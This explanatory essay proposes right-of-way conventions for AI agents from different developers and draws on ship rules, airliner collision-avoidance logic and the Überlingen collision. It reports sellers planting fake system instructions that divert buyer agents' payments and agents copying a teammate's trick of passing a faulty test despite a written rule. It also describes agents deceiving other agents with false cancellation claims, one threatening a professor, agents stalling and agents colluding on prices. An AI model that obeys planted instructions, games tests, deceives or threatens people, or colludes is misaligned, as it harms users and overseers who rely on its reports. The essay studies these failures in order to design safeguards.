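Taking the first offer can hurt the customer unless the offers are equally good. Suppose a meal is worth $22 to the customer, and the first restaurant to reply offers it for $12 while a slower one offers it for $10. An agent that takes the first offer makes its customer pay $2 more. If the first restaurant also lacks the live music the customer insisted on, the simulation counts its meal as worthless, so the customer loses $12 instead of gaining $12 at the slower restaurant. If agents took the first offer, businesses would have more reason to speed up their own agents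 than to improve their food.

In the manipulation tests, some businesses put false awards, invented reviews or warnings about their competitors in their descriptions. Others planted text that imitated system instructions and told the buyer's agent whom to choose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the planted instructions often diverted all the payments to the dishonest business. Stronger models have since replaced these, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current agents. The differences between models still matter, because a seller can easily try a trick on a stranger's agent and will sometimes meet a model on which it works.

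Bansal and colleagues did not test a rule against rewarding speed or against lying about awards. A convention that buyers collect offers until a stated deadline would remove most of the reward for speed, if the agents then compared the offers. Buyers have a reason to follow it because they get better deals. But a seller can gain by lying about awards while everyone else is honest, so a written convention on honesty would need somebody to check claims and exclude those who lie.

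### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, examined whether agents still follow a written rule when they see others break it. The 17 experiments used six leading models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions told every agent not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

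In most experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests, including the faulty one. The figures below are for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. They come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from others (working alone) | 7% |
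| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had checked it, nearly always marked as rejected | 34% |

The agents had the same written rule throughout, but they followed it only while their teammates appeared to. They seem to have treated acceptance as permission. Even with an empty record, 30 of 68 agents cheated when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Rejection did not stop the copying, perhaps because a rejected cheat still showed agents how to pass the test.

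The effect varied between models. A single accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate started higher, at 17%, but rose only to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. An agent that meets a stranger may not know which kind of model it is dealing with.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first of two problems, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, no agent copied the cheat, so exposure to cheating does not always cause it to spread.

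Warnings from honest agents held cheating in the networks to 12%. The warnings worked best before the system had approved the cheat. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record marked it as accepted. Under a written convention, automatic checks therefore must not reward violations, and reports of violations need to reach other agents quickly.

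These agents were teammates running the same model, so they were less like strangers than the mixed pairs were. Their interests did not conflict, but each could pass the test only by breaking the rule. A right-of-way convention is easier to sustain, because an agent that goes out of turn usually harms itself too. Imitation could even strengthen such a convention, since an agent that sees others keep right has good reason to do the same. The danger is greatest for rules that an agent can benefit from breaking on its own, such as a limit on how often it may request pages from a website.

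## A set of encounter rules for AI agents, and the objections to it

The Hanabi experiments suggest that a written convention can help AI agents work with strangers. Several groups have called for common rules for agents controlled by different parties, but most of their proposals concern identifying, testing and monitoring agents. They give little guidance on what an agent should do when it and a stranger try to get the same thing at the same time.

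### Who has called for common rules

Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025) compare AI agents with ships in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*. Ships broadcast their identity and position, while most AI agents are practically invisible to outsiders. The two authors call for registries of AI models, a unique identifier for each AI system and a central place to report incidents. They also call for international agreements and shared infrastructure through which agents can communicate and resolve conflicts. They mention collision avoidance but propose no equivalent of the give-way and stand-on roles.

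Bieńkiewicz works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which published a memo a year later. The memo drew on a workshop that the foundation had held with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* (2026) calls for five kinds of action:

- identify agents, with standard IDs and registries;
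- evaluate how they behave with other systems, including in conflict and collusion;
- monitor them continuously, with automatic containment that works at machine speed;
- report incidents before they spread;
- give companies incentives to behave well, through liability, insurance and purchasing standards.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that the Australian government funded and published, sorts cases by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may control every agent, several organisations may accept common rules (as sellers on a marketplace do), or agents may meet on the open internet with no common rules. For each case, the study lists what can go wrong, which controls might help and who could apply them. It makes no policy recommendations, but it advises organisations to treat any unfamiliar agent on the open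 internet as a possible adversary.

The most technical proposal is a "social harness", software that manages an agent's dealings with other people's agents. Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, divide it into five layers:

1. identities that nobody can forge;
2. reliable messaging that keeps messages in order;
3. a personal firewall that checks incoming and outgoing messages;
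4. shared norms about who may speak next and about what;
5. institutions that investigate misconduct and impose consequences.

The evidence offered for the proposal includes experiments in which agents scheduled meetings. Even honest agents did badly without norms. A professor's agent and a student's agent, both running on GPT-5.4, exchanged an average of 162 messages over a single meeting because they kept acknowledging each other after booking it. When several students wanted separate meetings, the professor's agent usually gave slots to whoever asked first, then turned later students away instead of moving an earlier booking to fit everyone in.

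Two other papers come closer to describing right-of-way rules. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, suggest a platform could use caps or priority queues if agents for well-resourced users kept taking all the appointment slots. Jansen (2026), in *From Human Negotiation to Agent Negotiation*, wants each traveller in automated traffic to have an agent that negotiates with others at merges and crossings, within shared safety rules.

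### Six rules for a contested booking

The example that follows is the author's own illustration, and no organisation has proposed its six rules.

Two musicians, Ana and Ben, each want to record on Friday, when only one session is left. A customer has to book the studio on one website and a sound engineer on another. Ana's agent has a ten-minute hold on the studio. Ben's agent, from a different developer, has a ten-minute hold on the engineer. Each agent needs what the other is holding, and neither website can settle the matter because each controls only half of the session. (If one website sold both halves, it could run a queue, and the agents would need no convention.)

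Suppose Friday is worth 10 to each musician and Monday, which still has several free sessions, is worth 6. An agent that releases its hold can book Monday. If both agents keep their holds until they expire, other customers will have filled Monday too, and both musicians get 0.

This is another version of the go-or-yield game. If the other agent keeps its hold with probability q, an agent gets 10(1 − q) on average by keeping its own hold and 6 by releasing it. The two are equal when q is 0.4. If both agents keep their holds with that probability, both musicians lose everything in 16% of encounters, nobody uses Friday in 36%, and one of them records on Friday in 48%. Each musician averages 6, the same as if both had given up on Friday at the start.

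The six rules adapt practices from ships and navies.

| Rule | What it requires here | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Take the role from a public fact | Add the last digits of the two holds' reference numbers. If the total is even, the agent with the studio has priority; if it is odd, the agent with the engineer does | The ships' relative positions |
| Yield early and visibly | The other agent signals "yielding" and releases its hold within 30 seconds | The give-way vessel's early, substantial turn |
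| Declare a course and keep it | The agent with priority states which session it will book, and books only that one | The stand-on vessel's steady course |
| Depart from the rules only to avoid a loss | If the other agent has not released its hold after 60 seconds, the agent with priority may withdraw and book Monday | Rule 17 and the departure clause |
| Use standard signals | "Proceeding", "yielding", "withdrawing" and "not under control" | Ships' lights and whistles |
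| Keep a log and review it | Each agent keeps a signed record, and the developers discuss disputed encounters every three months | The annual review between the American and Soviet navies |

Suppose the studio's reference number is 4417 and the engineer's is 8052. The last digits add up to 9, so Ben's agent has priority.

| Time | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:05 | Each agent asks the other to let go | Ben's agent signals "proceeding" and names the Friday session |
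| 10:00:10 | Each agent explains why its own user should have Friday | Ana's agent signals "yielding" and releases the studio |
| 10:00:15 | The agents keep arguing | Ben's agent books Friday, and Ana's agent books Monday |
| 10:10:00 | Both holds expire, and Monday is full | |

Over many encounters, each musician has priority half the time, so each averages 8 instead of 6. Ben's agent also doesn't need to trust Ana's very much. If it had to decide once and for all at 10:00:05, keeping its hold would make sense only if it were more than 60% sure that Ana's agent would yield. Under the departure clause, it can wait a minute to see whether Ana's agent yields and still get Monday.

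An agent sends the fourth signal, "not under control", when it can no longer follow the rules. If Ana's agent loses contact with its booking software, it sends this signal, and Ben's agent can book Monday at once instead of waiting for a release that may never come.

### How airliners agree on opposite manoeuvres

Airliners already carry a system that assigns roles in this way, the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses their replies to calculate the time until closest approach. According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an accident study by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, TCAS warns the crew about 48 seconds before closest approach when the aircraft is above 20,000 feet. At 35 seconds it instructs the crew to climb or descend, and they should respond within five seconds.

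If both aircraft climbed, they could still collide, so the two TCAS units have to choose opposite directions:

1. Each unit estimates whether climbing or descending would leave more space between the aircraft.
2. The unit that detects the danger first usually chooses first. If it chooses to climb, it sends a message that limits the other unit to descending.
3. The second unit chooses a descent and confirms it.
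4. If both units choose at the same moment and pick the same direction, the one with the higher transponder address reverses its choice.

The address is just an identification number, so this tie-break is as arbitrary as adding the last digits of two bookings, and it doesn't depend on which flight is more important. The units check again every second, according to the FAA, and can strengthen or reverse an instruction if the danger remains.

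Even this system needed changes after pilots began using it, partly because of a weakness when two aircraft were climbing or descending together and only one crew obeyed its instruction. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) reports that a change to the reversal logic was proposed in 2004 after observations in Europe. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (2009) tested a version with new reversal logic. A rule for AI agents would also have to work when one side breaks it.

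### Whose instruction wins

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency. Both aircraft had working TCAS units, which had coordinated opposite manoeuvres.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
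|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The air traffic controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order to descend |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, while the Tupolev's followed the controller. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller was working alone at two screens and had noticed the danger late. Maintenance had shut down the visual collision warning and the main telephone line, so a German controller who saw the danger could not get through by phone.

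Each crew was following its own procedures. The Tupolev's manual put the controller's instructions first, while the Boeing operator's manual clearly put TCAS first. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that ambiguous international rules had led national regulators and equipment makers to interpret the procedure differently. According to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, the international rules now also put TCAS first.

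The booking rules have the same gap. Suppose Ana tells her agent at 10:00:08, "Don't let go of the studio, whatever happens," but the shared rule requires the agent to release it. If one developer ranks the user's latest instruction first and another ranks the shared rule first, Ben's agent cannot predict what Ana's will do.

One solution is for agents to follow the shared rule over any instruction to take more than it allows, while still letting users order them to withdraw at any time. Withdrawing hurts only the user who orders it, while refusing to yield also harms the other agent's user. The drawback is that an agent will sometimes disobey its user, so developers would have to explain this in advance. The user may also be right, for example if the agent has misread a reference number.

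The case for such a strict ranking is stronger for aircraft than for AI agents. The German investigators reasoned that TCAS gives an instruction only after other safeguards have failed, when a discussion could use up the time left to escape. A booking agent might have an hour, and both agents could then pause while their users sort out the problem. Developers would still have to agree on when a pause is allowed.

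### How an agent could cheat

An agent could cheat to get priority. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent competing for a shared resource can misreport its need. The draft rules prevent this by ignoring urgency, but Ana's agent could still manipulate the numbers. It could cancel hold 4417 and take a new one, 4418, which would make the total even and give it priority. The best repair is to count only the numbers in force when the two holds first overlapped, but both websites would then have to keep old numbers visible. Ignoring urgency also means that a musician with a real deadline gets no help. A trusted third party could certify real emergencies, but someone would have to run that service and check the claims.

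An agent could get extra draws by running copies of itself under other names. When Ana's agent releases the studio, a copy could take it before Ben's agent does, and the new reference number would trigger a new draw. With four identities, Ana would win 15 times out of 16. Charging a fee for each hold is a poor defence. An agent that has lost a draw has a half chance of gaining 4 by trying again, so the fee would have to be more than 2 to discourage it. An honest user who paid 2 would average 6, the same as with no rules.

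A better fix is for the studio's website to pass the hold directly to Ben's agent, so that nobody can take it in between. Both websites would have to build this feature, and it wouldn't stop one user's copies from placing holds on every session in the week. Preventing that requires agent identifiers that can be traced to one responsible person or company, which bring privacy risks. People already run agents in large numbers. Reid and colleagues cite research on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in which investigators could trace more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human owners.

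An agent could exploit others that yield. Suppose Ana's agent never releases a hold. When Ben's agent has priority, it waits a minute and withdraws, so Ana gets 10 and Ben gets 6 every time. The departure clause protects Ben from a total loss, but it also rewards Ana's agent for refusing to yield.

Ben's agent could make stubbornness unprofitable by refusing to withdraw in more than 40% of these cases, but it would lose a Monday session worth 6 each time. Ben loses less if violations are penalized after a review. Ana gains 4 from each violation. If the penalty is to yield in later encounters, she loses an average of 2 in each, so it would have to cover more than two encounters if reviewers confirm every violation, or more than four if they confirm only half. However, reviewers will sometimes punish an honest agent whose message was lost, and a penalty is useless if the owner can start again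 under a new name.

A stubborn agent could also signal "not under control" as an excuse for keeping its hold. The websites could remove this incentive by cancelling the hold of any agent that sends the signal. But an honest agent would then lose its booking by reporting a fault, so its developer might be tempted to leave small faults unreported.

Finally, one agent could persuade another to abandon the rule. Chugh and colleagues had one agent falsely tell another that an existing appointment had been cancelled. The trick always worked when both agents ran on GPT-5.4. It worked 20% to 30% of the time when one of them ran on Claude Opus 4.8, though the researchers had refined the attack using GPT-5.4. Some agents acted on the claim even after noting that nobody had verified it. In another test, a student's agent sometimes got the appointment it was seeking by threatening to report the professor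 for discrimination.

Newer models may be harder to fool, but a false message can look exactly like a true one. The best fix is to have an ordinary program calculate the role and send the signals, so that the language model can't be persuaded to change them. Christie and colleagues' Kiko uses a similar separation to block contradictory messages. This approach is rigid, however. If the engineer really has fallen ill, the agents can react only if the rules include a signal for that.

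Stalling is harder to recognise as an attack, because an agent can answer promptly and politely without agreeing to anything. When three teaching assistants' agents tried to arrange a group meeting with a professor's agent in a shared conversation, they succeeded 90% of the time. After one of them began making excuses, the success rate fell to 0% in the all-GPT-5.4 group and 30% in the mixed group. The 60-second limit deals with stalling in a two-agent booking, but it also penalises an honest agent with a slow connection. For a larger group, the rules would also have to specify how many members are enough to go ahead.

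### Where the comparison breaks down

Two ships can measure the same distance and bearing with their own instruments, but Ana's and Ben's agents have nothing comparable to measure, so they depend on records that websites choose to publish. Sometimes no useful record exists. Reid and colleagues describe agents that draw on the same daily allowance for an online service and use it up before the day ends. This can happen without any agent detecting the others, and a right-of-way rule can't help agents that haven't detected each other.

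Two agents may interpret even a shared record differently. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent share an order for 18 units of coffee, dated 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent reads this as 18 bags on 7 March, and the supplier's as 18 crates on 3 July. Encounter rules therefore need agreed definitions for each kind of transaction, and a rule for bookings may be useless for editing a shared document.

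Software agents also act much faster than ships. Two ships may have 20 minutes to sort out a crossing because they are heavy and slow, but software can place and cancel a hold many times a second. The websites would have to create a delay, which they could do by making every hold last at least 30 seconds. That would be a minor inconvenience for a studio booking, but impossible in an advertising auction that finishes in milliseconds. Lee and colleagues also warn that a turn-taking system that works for a few agents may fail when many of them flood the channel with messages to get in first.

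An agent's behaviour can also change suddenly. A captain can learn how quickly a type of ship turns, but a software update may make last month's experience with an agent misleading. Developers could reduce this problem by keeping the rule-following program separate from the AI model and changing it rarely. TCAS works somewhat like this, using shared logic that specialists test before releasing each numbered version. But if someone finds a way to exploit the program, every agent may remain vulnerable until its developer installs the next version.

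The most serious difference is in what the parties want. Two ships seldom want the same patch of water for its own sake, and a collision is very bad for both. The studio rules work because the loser can still have Monday. If Monday were worth nothing to Ana, her agent would get 0 from yielding and 0 from a standoff, so it would have no reason of its own to yield. A convention alone cannot fix this. The designers could add a consolation, such as priority next time, but someone would have to keep track of what each user was owed.

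*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts failures between agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, according to the agents' incentives. The six rules mainly address miscoordination. They can limit a conflict when both sides have something to lose, but they can make collusion easier.

### When coordination becomes collusion

Suppose two studios use AI agents to set prices. A Friday session costs either studio $70 to provide, and competition keeps the price at $80. The agents then apply the six rules to customers instead of bookings. A public number determines which studio has priority for the next customer. That studio declares a price of $100 and keeps to it, while the other yields by quoting $120. The customer pays $20 more than under competition, and the studios take turns.

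Each rule helps the studios to collude. The public number divides the market fairly between them, the signals prevent misunderstandings, and the log shows when one studio has undercut the other. Both studios profit from colluding, so the arrangement is easier to sustain than an honest convention that costs a company money. As Reid and colleagues note, collusion usually benefits the organisations that run the agents and harms consumers.

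Buyers can collude too. Ana's agent doesn't harm the studio by yielding, because the price of the session is fixed. If the studio were auctioning the session, yielding would remove the only rival bid and let Ben buy it cheaply.

The rules should therefore cover only the order in which agents use something whose price they do not set. The standard signals should have no place for a price, a quantity or a customer's name. An independent body should run the review, because competitors meeting privately to discuss their agents' conduct could easily use the meeting to fix prices. The naval example is a poor guide here, since low publicity helped the American and Soviet officers make concessions. An independent review would be slower and more expensive, and developers might be less frank in it.

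These limits would stop agents from using the rules to collude, but agents could still collude without the rules. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% after stations with one or two competitors adopted pricing algorithms, which had no explicit way to communicate. They also cite simulations in which agents running on language models reached prices above the competitive level. An agent only has to learn that rivals match every price cut and often follow a price rise. Detecting such collusion requires watching prices across the whole market, because each agent's messages may look innocent.

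### Who could write, test and enforce the rules

In aviation, several organisations share the work. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, developed the TCAS logic. MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a technical centre of the FAA tested it in simulations meant to expose its limits. The FAA has required TCAS on airliners with more than 30 passenger seats in US airspace since 30 December 1993. The separation matters because an organisation that tests its own rule may overlook the same cases it failed to consider when writing it.

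No regulator has comparable authority over every AI agent that can make a booking. The foundation that hosts MCP and A2A could write encounter rules as an extension to those protocols, and many developers could adopt them quickly. But its largest members also sell agents, so they should not decide alone which agents get priority. A public standards body could give users, small developers and competition authorities a say, though it would probably take longer. The choice of body matters less for a tie-break based on random digits than for a rule about emergencies or identity checks.

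A useful test would pair agents from different developers, including some that stall, lie or ignore their turn. Reid and colleagues suggest a shared testing environment where companies enter their agents and see the results. Without one, a company has to make up unfamiliar agents or use copies of its own, which they consider less realistic. The Hanabi experiments support that concern. The test should also count how often the rules leave a session unused, since an agent could avoid every standoff by always yielding.

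Websites are in the best position to enforce the rules at first. The studio's and the engineer's websites could require agents to follow them, cancel the holds of those that don't, and suspend repeat offenders. Such enforcement would cover only customers of those two websites. A website that runs its own agent would have a reason to favour it, so agents' owners would need somewhere else to appeal.

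On the open internet, even the first step is missing. Reid and colleagues find that the technical standards for agent credentials are mature, but no widely trusted organisation issues them. Their closest comparison is Let's Encrypt, which issues free encryption certificates to websites. They think a standards body with government funding might be best placed to organise something similar for agents, but none has done so.

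The groups that want common rules have not settled who should do what. Chugh and colleagues leave the choice of policies and penalties to future work. In September 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026) invited standards and security specialists to discuss which organisations should carry out the memo's five actions.

Courts and insurers could put some pressure on developers and owners to follow the rules before any regulator acts. After a collision at sea, a judge compares each crew's conduct with the published rules and divides the blame. If Ana's agent ignored a published convention and Ben lost a recording session as a result, he could use the breach as evidence that the agent's developer or owner had been careless. An insurer could charge less for agents that had passed a shared test. Both depend on a reliable log and a way to find out who was responsible for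 the agent.
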